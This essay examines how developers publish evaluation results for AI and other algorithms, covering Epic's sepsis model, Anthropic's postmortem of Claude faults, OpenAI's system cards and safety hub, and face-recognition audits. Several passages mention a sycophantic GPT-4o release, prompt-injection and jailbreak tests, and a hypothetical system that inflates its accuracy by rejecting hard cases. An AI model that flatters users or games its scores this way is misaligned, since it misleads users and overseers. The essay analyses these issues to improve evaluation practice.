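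In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital. They found an area under the curve of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The area under the curve is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total. About 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis. The model caught 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 33%. Only 183 of the patients it caught had not already received timely antibiotics, so staff would have had to assess about 38 flagged patients for each one the alert might have helped.

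The two accuracy figures differ mainly because Epic and the researchers defined sepsis differently. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened. The researchers used clinical criteria closer to the government's and ignored scores that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition was not the one that mattered to patients. The original model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection.

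Epic disputed the study in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. It argued that the researchers had picked a low alert level, suited to a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients. It also said the model would probably have caught 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. The first point is a fair objection to the number of false alarms, since each hospital can choose its own alert level. But that level doesn't affect the area under the curve, so it doesn't explain the score of 0.63.

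Results varied widely from one hospital to another. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside studies of the same model with results ranging from 0.47 to 0.83. Performance could also decline at the hospitals using the model. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* describes an analysis by the news site STAT in which the model's predictive value dropped significantly over time.

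Epic released a new model in August 2022. The company had started work on it in February 2021, months before the Michigan study appeared, so that study can't have been the original reason for the change. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* reported that Epic had switched to the international definition of sepsis. Epic also began to recommend training the model on each hospital's own data before using it on patients, according to documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*.

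*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the original and updated models on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, and the updated model performed better. Its area under the curve was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. With each model set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the updated model had sepsis, about twice the share for the original. The study didn't test whether the alerts saved lives.

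The alert level that caught 60% of cases ranged from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many patients or give its staff too many alarms. The 60% also excludes patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, because the model can't score them reliably. These patients made up 30% of cases at Michigan, so the model caught about 42% of all cases there.

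Wong and colleagues acknowledge that alerts may have influenced the orders that defined sepsis and so inflated the new model's accuracy. A large error is less likely because the recorded rate of sepsis didn't change significantly when the new model arrived, and because the hospitals had already been using alerts from the original model, which then ran without issuing alerts. Epic told the researchers that more than 100 organisations still used the original model in August 2025.

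In the US, the FDA loosened some of its guidance on decision-support software in January 2026, but it still treats sepsis alerts as medical devices, according to a summary by CITI Program. In January 2025, the federal office that certifies health-record software began requiring vendors to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool, including how the developer had validated the tool and would monitor it. In October 2026 the office finalised a rule that removes this requirement from 28 December.

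Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports the office's reasons: clinicians rarely opened the information, compliance was costly, and algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and anti-discrimination rules. A large majority of the public comments opposed the removal, and some commenters argued that the main readers were hospital staff who buy and oversee software. The critics have the better argument about drift, because a hospital needs a validation figure to judge whether a tool has got worse, even though a nurse on shift has no use for one. Hospitals can still demand the same information in their contracts.

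### Three faults in Claude

In early August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback, but it opened an investigation in late August after the complaints became more frequent and persistent. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, traced the problem to three overlapping faults in the systems that run the models. The company denied that it ever lowers quality because of demand or server load.

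The first fault began on 5 August, when a routing error started sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic between servers made the error far more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of people using Claude Code had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users had one bad answer after another while others noticed nothing.

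The second fault came from a wrong setting that Anthropic introduced on 25 August. It occasionally gave a high probability to words or characters that should have been very unlikely, so a user who asked a question in English might see Thai script in the middle of the reply.

A day later, Anthropic released new code for choosing each next word and removed an older workaround because it believed it had fixed the underlying problem. The workaround had been hiding another bug, which sometimes made a shortcut for finding the most probable words return completely wrong results. Whether the bug appeared depended on what else the computer was doing, including whether debugging tools were on.

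Anthropic's tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company also admitted relying too heavily on "noisy" evaluations, whose scores vary a lot by chance. Suppose Claude normally fails 10% of test questions but fails half of those that are misrouted. If 0.8% of questions are misrouted, the overall failure rate rises only to 10.3%. A tester would need about 140,000 questions per version to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. If 16% are misrouted, the failure rate rises to 16.4%, and about 435 questions per version would be enough.

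Privacy rules slowed the investigation as well, because engineers had limited access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback. Symptoms differed between platforms, and the complaints seemed to have no single cause. When complaints surged on 29 August, staff didn't immediately connect them with that day's change in traffic.

Anthropic reversed the setting that caused the stray characters on 2 September and released a fix for the routing error two days later. It withdrew the faulty word-selection code from one model on 4 September and from another on 12 September, after noticing complaints consistent with the bug. It then replaced the shortcut with an exact method, which was slightly less efficient.

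The company also added a check for unexpected characters, developed evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and promised to run quality tests continuously on the live service. It planned better tools for investigating complaints while preserving privacy, and said it would still need users to report problems. In April 2026 users again noticed a decline that internal tests had missed, this time after the company added the new line to Claude Code's system prompt.

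## What publishing results means and what is published now

Anthropic published its account of the three faults in Claude only after it had fixed them. Users could have learned of the faults earlier from a public table of Claude's test scores, updated weekly, provided the tests were sensitive enough to detect them. Both count as publishing results, so a company can truthfully claim to publish its evaluations while leaving out most of what a particular reader needs.

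### Four choices

A company that publishes its results can release only a score, or add the method, the test questions or transcripts of the system's answers. Each addition lets readers check more of the work, but some carry risks, such as showing attackers a jailbreak that works.

An evaluator also has to choose who sees each part of its results. Canada's AI safety institute, in its post for the AAIMES Network, distinguishes three audiences: the general public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the system's developer, who may need every detail of a weakness to fix it. An evaluator could publish how often jailbreaks succeeded but send the jailbreaks themselves only to the developer.

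A score published at release describes the version the company tested beforehand. If the company keeps rerunning the test and publishes the dated results, readers can also see whether the system has changed since.

Finally, an outside evaluator doesn't always control whether its report is published or what goes into it. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, evaluated GPT-5 under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the public report. METR disclosed this at the top of the report and noted that no other report on its website had needed such approval.

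### One result published in three ways

Suppose the supermarket announces that its chatbot is "97% accurate on prices". Shoppers can't tell how many prices staff checked, when they checked them or what they counted as a right answer, so they have little reason to trust the next price they see.

Now suppose the supermarket also publishes its method. One Monday in June, staff asked the chatbot for the prices of 250 products. It declined to answer for 50 of them, and staff left those out of the score. It got 194 of the other 200 right, which is 97%. Readers can now calculate that the chatbot gave the right price for only 78% of the products (194 of 250). They can also calculate that the 95% confidence interval for the answered questions is about 94% to 99%, so a rival's chatbot that scored 95% may be just as accurate.

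In a full report, the supermarket would publish every question and answer, along with the results from earlier weeks. Readers might then find that all six wrong answers concerned the 20 products on special offer, so the chatbot got 30% of those wrong and none of the other 180. Shoppers would know to check the prices of special offers themselves. If the chatbot had made no such mistakes in the previous four weeks, the most likely cause would be a new fault in its link to the data on offers.

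The supermarket would have told the truth in all three cases. A bare score can be enough to show whether this week's result is worse than last week's on the same test, but a shopper can't use it to judge how far to rely on the chatbot.

### What a report should contain

The Canadian institute proposes that evaluators publish at least:

- the purpose of the test and the kind of use it represents
- the method, including what they measured and how
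- the model or system they tested, with its settings
- the uncertainty in the results and the limits on what they show
- any conflicts of interest.

The AAIMES Network post explains what these mean in practice. A failure rate means something very different when the test represents an ordinary user who asks once than when it represents an attacker who rewords a request hundreds of times. If a model judge graded the answers, readers need to know its version, its instructions and how many of its grades people checked. They also need to know how old the questions are, because the right answer to "Who is the current Prime Minister of Canada?" changes. The institute would expect more disclosure for systems that could do more harm.

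A score can change substantially with the scoring method. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for the models that ChatGPT began using in August 2026, reports scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions. Longer answers tend to score higher on this test because they have more chances to include something the graders reward. OpenAI therefore deducts 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers. With this adjustment, the new GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.0 and GPT-5.5 Instant scored 51.4, a gain of 3.6 points. Without it, the scores were 52.1 and 50.9, a gain of 1.2. OpenAI published both sets of scores and the average length of the answers, so readers can choose between the two comparisons.

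What a published result means depends on the purpose of the test. OpenAI warns that error rates on its main safety tests don't represent ordinary use, because the tests use deliberately difficult conversations. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI also piloted an estimate based on a broadly representative sample of user conversations, using the method of Williams and colleagues.

The Canadian list is a good standard for a single evaluation, but readers of a routine evaluation also need the date of the test, the previous score on the same questions, and a note of anything that changed between the two tests, including the grader.

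### Scores with and without safeguards

A developer has to decide whether to run safety tests on the model alone or on the model together with its filters and other protections. There is a good case for publishing both results.

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 10% of test attacks, and a filter blocks 90% of those answers. Users receive harmful answers to 1% of the attacks. In the next version, the model gives harmful answers to 20% of the attacks, but a better filter blocks 95% of those answers, so users still receive harmful answers to 1% of the attacks.

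| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers from the model alone | 10% | 20% |
| Harmful answers that get past the filter | 1% | 1% |

If the developer published only the bottom row, a business that uses the model without the filter would not learn that its risk had doubled. If it published only the top row, people who use the chatbot on the developer's website would think they were in more danger than before. Together, the rows show that the system now depends much more on its filter. The developer should also report wrongful refusals with the filter on.

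OpenAI mostly publishes the top row. It tested the August 2026 models without system-level safeguards, to check that the models' own behaviour was good enough. GPT-5.6 Sol performed about as well as its predecessor in every category of banned content except gore and sexual content. OpenAI said ChatGPT has an additional safeguard to stop graphic erotic content from reaching users, but the published score excludes that safeguard, so it doesn't show how well the whole system works.

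The card for GPT-6 Astra reports tests run under more varied conditions. OpenAI ran most of them without the production safeguards but kept the protections for under-18s when it tested behaviour towards teenagers. It also ran some tests on self-harm and violence with a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations. Readers therefore have to check the conditions of each test before comparing scores.

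Even complete scores don't show that a system is safe. Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety practices, has criticised the companies for not explaining why their results imply safety. OpenAI's August card gives a partial explanation for biological weapons. OpenAI treats a model as "Critical" if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. It thinks designing a new pathogen is an important obstacle, so it tests skills such as protein design. Neither new model reached OpenAI's threshold on the two tests it counted, and the company concluded that neither needed to be treated as Critical.

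But OpenAI acknowledges that its tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do, because better prompting or further training might bring out more ability. To complete the argument, OpenAI would have to estimate how much ability its tests might have missed and show that the threshold leaves enough room for it.

### OpenAI's Safety Evaluations Hub

On 14 May 2025, about two weeks after withdrawing the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, OpenAI launched a web page for safety scores. Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* reported that the company was supposed to update it regularly. OpenAI was also under pressure over its testing. The Financial Times had reported in April that staff did not have enough time to finish tests properly before releases, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*.

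In OpenAI's *Safety evaluations hub* (2025), the company explained that system cards describe a model at launch, while the hub would let it share results "on an ongoing basis". Visitors could compare several models on four kinds of test:

| Test | What OpenAI measured |
|---|---|
| Disallowed content | Unsafe answers, and refusals of harmless requests |
| Jailbreaks | Safety against common attacks from research and attacks written by people |
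| Hallucinations | Factual accuracy and how often the model made things up |
| Instruction hierarchy | Whether the model followed the higher-priority instruction when two conflicted |

The last test matters to businesses that build products on OpenAI's models, because they need the model to follow their instructions even when a user tries to override them. According to eWeek, scores for conflicts between a developer's instructions and a user's ranged from 0.15 to 0.77. A business could use these scores to rule out some models.

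OpenAI described the hub as a snapshot containing only some of its safety tests. The tests covered only text, and the models couldn't search the web during the hallucination tests, although OpenAI expected searching to improve some results. None of the four kinds of test measured sycophancy, the fault that had just led OpenAI to withdraw a model, so a customer checking the hub that May would not have found it.

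It is unclear how long OpenAI kept the hub up to date. In October 2025 OpenAI still linked to it in an overview of its safety work. A set of online notes called *OpenAI Safety Evaluations Hub* mentions a version of one hallucination test that was not on the hub in May 2025, which suggests OpenAI revised the hub at least once after that.

By November 2026 OpenAI was publishing its results on another site, *Deployment safety*, whose front page doesn't mention the 2025 hub. The new site covers far more than the hub, including image generation, voice, cybersecurity and the behaviour of AI agents. But its front page is a list of documents, so a visitor who wants the latest scores for one model has to find the right card and check whether OpenAI has since changed the model.

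Even a model's name may not be enough to identify the version tested. On 6 August 2026, OpenAI put a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT but kept the July version in Codex, its programming tool. OpenAI distinguishes the two by month in its card, but a score quoted for "GPT-5.6 Sol" without the month could refer to either.

### How much companies disclose

Anthropic also publishes long system cards. In *GPT-5.6*, the blogger thezvi called OpenAI's card for that model "a light read" and said it lacked much of what Anthropic's cards contain. This is one reader's judgement, but Anthropic also ranks ahead in a survey with more explicit criteria.

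*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on whether they disclosed 100 kinds of information. IBM came top with 95 points out of 100, and xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI finished in the middle. Anthropic got credit for nearly everything that OpenAI disclosed, and for other items as well. OpenAI did better only on disclosing its reward scheme for people who report flaws in its AI and its policy on keeping and deleting data.

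The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025, which the researchers report as 40. (The 2026 version of Wan and colleagues' paper is a journal publication of the same scores.) The drop of 17 or 18 points is not a reliable measure of lost openness, because three parts of the survey changed.

The researchers rewrote the list of 100 items for the first time since the index began. They added sections on how people use models and how companies monitor them after release, and they asked for more specific information about risks and abilities. They also scored a different group of companies, which included xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek for the first time. In 2024 every company submitted its own report, and in doing so companies revealed new information on an average of 16.6 items. But in 2025 the researchers had to compile the information themselves for six of the 13 companies, including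 Anthropic and Mistral.

Some of the decline is real, however. Six companies that the index had also scored in 2024 lost an average of 15.5 points each, so low-scoring newcomers can't explain all of it. Mistral lost 37 points, OpenAI 14, Google 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2, while Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, as Stanford HAI notes. At least one company also clearly disclosed less. In 2024, AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions involved in training its model, but in 2025 it did not.

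Wan and colleagues found that companies usually tested their flagship models widely but often gave outsiders too little detail to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers can't tell how much that overlap has raised a score.

The index is a poor guide to routine evaluation, however. It gives companies credit for testing a model's abilities and risks before release and publishing the results at release. Seven items cover monitoring after release, including whether the company reports security incidents and summarises users' feedback. But none of the 100 items covers publishing new test scores for a model already in use, so a company could get full marks without doing so.

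### Developers' reports and outsiders' studies

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) looked more closely at how much detail published evaluations give. It covered 186 reports that developers issued when releasing models and 183 later sources, such as research papers and leaderboards. It examined seven topics: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance between groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content.

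For each topic, a document got 0 if it reported no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results with limited explanation of the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the results. For example, a developer that wrote only "we check for bias" would get 1, while a developer that gave a score on a named test would get 2. Developers' release reports averaged 0.72, compared with 2.62 for third-party evaluations.

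The gap is probably too large for the method alone to explain, but the method does widen it. Reuel and colleagues found outside papers by searching for each topic and kept only peer-reviewed ones, apart from some that team members added by hand. A paper on bias would therefore nearly always contain a detailed evaluation of bias. They included a developer's release report whether or not it discussed bias, and gave it 0 if it didn't. So the figures show that someone looking for detail on these topics will usually find little in a release report, not that an outsider's evaluation is nearly four times as good as a developer's evaluation of the same thing.

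Outsiders can test a model for bias through its API, but they depend on the developer for facts about energy use or the pay of data workers. Only about 12% of the developers' reports mentioned these workers' labour, and outsiders hardly covered it either. Reuel and colleagues also interviewed developers about why they leave such topics out, and some mentioned the risk of looking bad.

The scores for individual companies don't match those in the Transparency Index. Meta averaged 1.18 and Google 1.17, ahead of OpenAI at 0.74 and Anthropic at 0.51. One reason is that Reuel and colleagues left out most of the tests for dangerous abilities that take up much of Anthropic's and OpenAI's system cards. Another is that each company's average includes old models. Meta got full marks for reporting on bias in Llama 1 and Llama 2 in 2023 but only 1 for Llama 4 in 2025, so its average is a misleading guide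 to its recent practice.

The trend over time depends on the topic. Reporting on environmental costs fell from an average of 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later. Reuel and colleagues also describe a decline in reporting on bias, but that decline is less steady. The average rose from 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.09 in the third, its highest since early 2023. That quarter included only 11 models, so a few good reports can change the average a lot.

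### How much publication is routine

Neither survey measured how often developers repeat a test on a deployed system and publish the new result. Reuel and colleagues studied the underlying models, not the finished products. Their figures do suggest that developers publish much less after release than at release, since only 31 of the 183 later sources contained a developer's results for its own models and the rest came entirely from outsiders.

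The examples in public view differ in what prompts them:

| Publication | What prompts it | Can readers follow one measure over time? |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's crash data | The calendar, about every three months in 2026 | Yes, though the main figure combines all versions of the software |
| OpenAI's 2025 hub | Periodic updates, as OpenAI planned it | This was its purpose |
| OpenAI's system cards and updates | A new or changed model | Partly, because the tests and graders change |
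| Anthropic's scores for political even-handedness | A new model | Partly, for the same reason |
| Anthropic's accounts of faults in Claude | Complaints and an investigation | No |

Of these, only Waymo's data is clearly routine in the full sense, and it is a count of harm rather than a test of behaviour. Some laws require regular reports, but AI developers mostly time their voluntary publications to product launches.

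Those launches are now so frequent that the results can look routine. After the August update, OpenAI published a system card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) on 7 October, *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 26 October and *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. Many of the same headings recur, including jailbreaks, health and hallucinations. But a fault like those in Claude in August 2025 could appear and disappear between two releases without affecting any published score. This gap is serious because Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour often varied more during one model's use than between models.

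OpenAI has sometimes published comparisons of a product before and after an update. In October 2025 it compared the 15 August version of ChatGPT's default model with the one launched on 3 October, using new tests of how the model responds to people in distress. In August 2026 it reported that the new GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant in simulated conversations about self-harm. A trial with real users had shown no increase in bad responses, and OpenAI promised to investigate the difference after launch. A follow-up with dated results from real use would be the kind of routine publication that is mostly missing now.

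The cards also contain some retesting of older models. When OpenAI compares a new model with an older one, it uses scores from the latest version of the older model, which may differ from those it published at that model's launch. Each card can therefore include newer results for a system that people already use. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and questions change between cards, so readers can't compare these scores directly with the old ones.

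The August card included tests of whether hidden instructions in connected apps and search results could mislead the model. Four weeks later, OpenAI dropped both tests from the card for GPT-6 Astra because recent models had nearly perfect scores. That is sensible when the purpose is to compare new models, but such tests are still useful for routine evaluation, because a sudden fall in the score would show that something had broken.

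A developer that updates its tests can still compare new results with old ones if it runs both versions of the tests on the same model. OpenAI did this for some of its alignment tests in September 2026, adding Astra's scores on the revised tests to the card that already listed its scores on the earlier ones. It also corrected Astra's HealthBench scores after finding that it had set up the test wrongly, and recorded both changes in a dated log. If each deployed system had a similar log, readers could tell whether a new score reflected a change in the system, a change in the test or the correction of a mistake.

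## The case for publishing

A dated log of scores is useful only if somebody reads it and acts on it. The four main arguments for companies to publish their results are that buyers could choose better products, outsiders could find mistakes in the tests, public comparison could push companies to improve, and people may have a right to evidence about systems that affect them. Researchers, including economists and doctors, have tested parts of these arguments in studies of face-analysis software, restaurants and heart surgeons.

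### Helping buyers choose

Raman and colleagues argue that disclosure can put market pressure on companies to behave better. This works only if buyers see the results before they choose, understand them, and have a better product to switch to. The results also have to describe the product buyers will get.

Diners in Los Angeles County seem to have been in this position. In 1998 the county introduced window cards showing each restaurant's hygiene inspection grade: A for a score of at least 90 out of 100, B for 80 to 89 and C for 70 to 79. The economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie studied the cards in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003). Cities within the county made the cards compulsory at different times, so Jin and Leslie could compare restaurants that had to display one with restaurants that didn't yet. They estimated that compulsory cards raised the revenue of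 A restaurants by 5.7% and of B restaurants by 0.7%, and cut the revenue of C restaurants by 1%. Inspection scores went up, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%.

The fall in illness was the most important result, because higher inspection scores might only have meant more generous inspectors. In 2019 Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader cast doubt on it in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, a reanalysis with more hospital data. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state before Los Angeles introduced its cards, so illness there would probably have fallen anyway. They found the same effect in other Southern California counties, which had not changed their grading. The study is therefore no longer good evidence that the cards made food safer, though it's still reasonable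 to believe that diners responded to the grades, since the criticism concerns illness.

Heart patients in Pennsylvania made much less use of published results. The state published a guide giving death rates for named hospitals and surgeons. *Use of Public Performance Reports*, a 1998 study by Eric Schneider and Arnold Epstein, surveyed 474 bypass patients and found that only 12% had known about the guide before their operation. Fewer than 1% knew the correct rating of their hospital or surgeon and said it had mattered much to their choice. Heart patients have less freedom to choose than diners comparing restaurant grades, because they often have little time and go where a doctor sends them.

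Most people who use a chatbot probably won't read a system card, but organisations that buy AI have more time and expertise. An airport choosing face-recognition software, for example, can consult a public table of named algorithms and their error rates for men and women born in four regions. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) explains how to read the table. In one of its examples, searches for East Asian women who were not in the database produced false matches about 200 times as often as searches for European women. The database held about 3.4 times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, which creates more chances of a false match but explains only a small part of the gap. The airport may not have to trade accuracy for fairness, since NIST (2019) found that the most equitable algorithms also ranked among the most accurate.

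But the table covers prototypes that developers submitted to NIST, and NIST warns that its false-match rates don't carry over to other databases. The airport could use the table to draw up a shortlist, and would then have to test the finished products on its own passengers.

### Letting outsiders find mistakes

According to *Outsider Oversight*, regulators, academics, journalists and other third parties have found some of the most striking cases of algorithmic bias. If a company publishes its method and data along with its score, these third parties can check the test as well as the system. To do this they need enough detail, as well as skill, time and a way to make the company or its customers take notice.

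Outside testing can reveal what a company's own figures leave out, as it did with IBM's software for labelling faces as male or female. IBM reported that the software mislabelled only 3.46% of darker-skinned women. When outside researchers tested it in August 2018, they measured an error rate of 16.97%. They found that IBM had counted only answers with a confidence score above 99%. Both figures may be correct, but a customer who needed a label for every photograph would have had an error rate much closer to 17%.

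Corrections can take a long time. Ho and his co-authors published their reanalysis of the restaurant grades 16 years after the original study. That may be acceptable in economics, but a chatbot's developer may have replaced the model several times before anyone finds a mistake in its test.

Outsiders can find faults even when a company publishes no results, as users did with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. Dai and colleagues point out that this fault affected a wide range of users and often produced funny posts, while other serious faults may affect only a small group and never attract attention online. Published results are more valuable for these less visible faults, provided the evaluator breaks the results down by group.

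### Pushing companies to improve

The argument from public comparison assumes that a company will care about a bad score and can fix the fault, and that the fix will improve the product as well as the score. The best-known evidence in AI comes from two audits of software like IBM's.

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that classify gender from photos of faces. Two existing test sets consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people, so a product could do well on them while failing on darker faces. The researchers therefore collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries, and a dermatologist classified their skin types. In April and May 2017, the products labelled 88% to 94% of all faces correctly, but they mislabelled 20.8% to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, compared with at most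 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

The researchers sent their paper to the three companies in December 2017 with the company names removed, then published the results with the names in February 2018. All three companies released new versions within about seven months of the private notice. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named.

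| Company | Named in the first audit? | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

In 2018 every named company was more accurate for darker-skinned women than either of the two unnamed companies. The named companies' overall error rates also fell, by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points, so they had not improved results for darker-skinned women by making the product worse for everyone else.

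This comparison can't prove that publication caused the improvement. Nobody tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have improved just as much from a worse start. The comparison also covers only five companies, and the researchers didn't choose at random which ones to name. Microsoft and IBM both mentioned *Gender Shades* when they announced their new versions, which is some direct evidence of a link. Kairos had also publicly responded to the audit but still misclassified more than a fifth of darker-skinned women, so either knowing about the problem wasn't enough or Kairos needed more time.

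It's also hard to separate the effect of publication from that of the private warning. IBM released its new version 66 days after the researchers sent it the paper, and only about two weeks after the press coverage began. It probably did much of the work before the results were public, although it knew they soon would be.

### What later tests found

*Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) retested Microsoft and Amazon in October 2019, along with Clarifai, which no earlier audit had covered, using photographs of 80 celebrities. When the products labelled faces as male or female, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst groups was 0.25 percentage points for Microsoft and 0.5 for Amazon, both of which had already been publicly audited, and 19.1 for Clarifai. These results fit the idea that naming a company pushes it to improve.

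But when Microsoft's and Amazon's products guessed people's ages, they were about 29 percentage points less accurate for darker-skinned women than for the group they handled best. The companies may have fixed only the task that auditors had measured. Or part of the gap may come from the difficulty of guessing ages, since Amazon's guesses were within the allowed margin of eight years only 58% of the time.

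The improvement didn't fully carry over to new faces either. *Breaking the Global North Stereotype* (Jaiswal, Ganai and colleagues, 2024) found that on the same male-or-female task with the celebrity photographs, the accuracy of Microsoft, Amazon and Face++ differed by less than one percentage point between men and women. On photographs of women who played cricket for India, Pakistan, Bangladesh or the West Indies, Microsoft was right 88% of the time, Amazon 82% and Face++ 61%. All three were right at least 98.8% of the time for male cricketers from the same places.

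Face++ labelled about 96% of darker-skinned women correctly in August 2018. The later figure of 61% came from photographs of different people, so the fall doesn't mean that the product got worse. But a buyer in India who relied on the 2018 figure would have been badly misled.

### Surgeons who avoided sicker patients

Some organisations can raise a score by avoiding difficult cases, without fixing anything. In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began to publish death rates after heart bypass surgery. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill each patient was, but a surgeon can notice risks that are not in the official records. A surgeon who turned away patients with those risks would look better in the published figures.

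*Is More Information Better?* (2003), by David Dranove, Daniel Kessler, Mark McClellan and Mark Satterthwaite, looked for this behaviour in records from 1987 to 1994 from Medicare, the US insurance programme for older people. They compared changes in the two states with changes elsewhere. They followed everyone who had a heart attack as well as those who had surgery, because surgeons' choice of patients affects who has surgery but not who has a heart attack.

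After publication began, bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania were healthier than the trend in other states would have predicted. Their hospital costs in the year before surgery, which Dranove and his co-authors used as a measure of illness, fell by roughly 4% to 5% relative to other states. Publication also made sicker patients more likely to go to hospitals that were good at treating them. But overall, costs rose and health got worse, especially among sicker heart-attack patients. They concluded that publishing the rates had done more harm than good, at least in the short run.

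Eric Peterson and colleagues reached a more favourable view of New York in a 1998 study. They found that deaths within 30 days of bypass surgery among Medicare patients fell by 33% there between 1987 and 1992, compared with 19% nationally. They found no sign that New Yorkers were increasingly having to leave the state for surgery. Better care may well explain some of the fall in deaths. But the study covered only people who had surgery, so it can't show what happened to people whom surgeons turned away. The design that Dranove and his co-authors used is therefore better suited to the question.

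### Avoiding hard cases with AI

An AI system can turn people away too. Suppose a company sells an app that checks photographs of moles for skin cancer, and publishes the app's accuracy every month. One month, 1,000 people use it. The company then makes the app reject more photographs as too unclear to assess. The next month, the mix of users is the same, but the app rejects the 100 hardest photographs of darker skin, 60 of which it would have assessed correctly.

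| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers, lighter skin | 760 of 800 (95%) | 760 of 800 (95%) |
| Right answers, darker skin | 150 of 200 (75%) | 90 of 100 (90%) |
| Published accuracy | 910 of 1,000 (91%) | 850 of 900 (94%) |

The published accuracy rises by 3 points and the gap between the groups shrinks from 20 points to 5, although the app is no better at reading photographs. Half the users with darker skin now get no answer. The app would have given 40 of them a wrong answer, so this could be an improvement if they go to a doctor, but it could be much worse if they assume they don't have cancer.

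Readers could detect the change if the company also published how many photographs the app rejected in each group. Better still, it could report correct answers as a share of everyone who sent a photograph, much as Dranove and his co-authors counted everyone who had a heart attack. That share fell from 75% to 45% for people with darker skin.

A chatbot could score higher by refusing difficult medical questions, unless the evaluator counts refusals as failures, as Vals AI did in one of its scores for Claude Fable 5. A driverless-taxi company could lower its crash rate by keeping its cars parked in fog. That would be a sensible safety measure, but the company should say how often it does so, because passengers would otherwise think the cars had become better at driving.

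### A right to evidence

Buolamwini and Gebru argue that monitoring the accuracy of face recognition for different groups is necessary to protect citizens' rights and to keep software vendors and the police accountable to the public. This argument could hold even if publishing the results never led a company to improve anything. It assumes that people have a right to know the reasons when someone uses a system to make a serious decision about them, that test results are part of those reasons, and that the results have to be public.

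The case of Christopher Gatlin supports such a right. Police arrested him for an assault he did not commit after face-recognition software matched him to the suspect, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. He spent 17 months in jail, and clearing his name took two years. He had not chosen the software and could not have opted out.

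His case also shows that a test result from the wrong conditions can be worse than none. The police had used a grainy photograph of a hooded, partly hidden face. Modern face recognition makes about one error in 1,000 in good conditions, and that figure alone would have made the match look more convincing than it was. Gatlin needed an error rate for photographs like the one the police used. Even that might not have prevented the arrest, since the police went ahead without other evidence to support the match.

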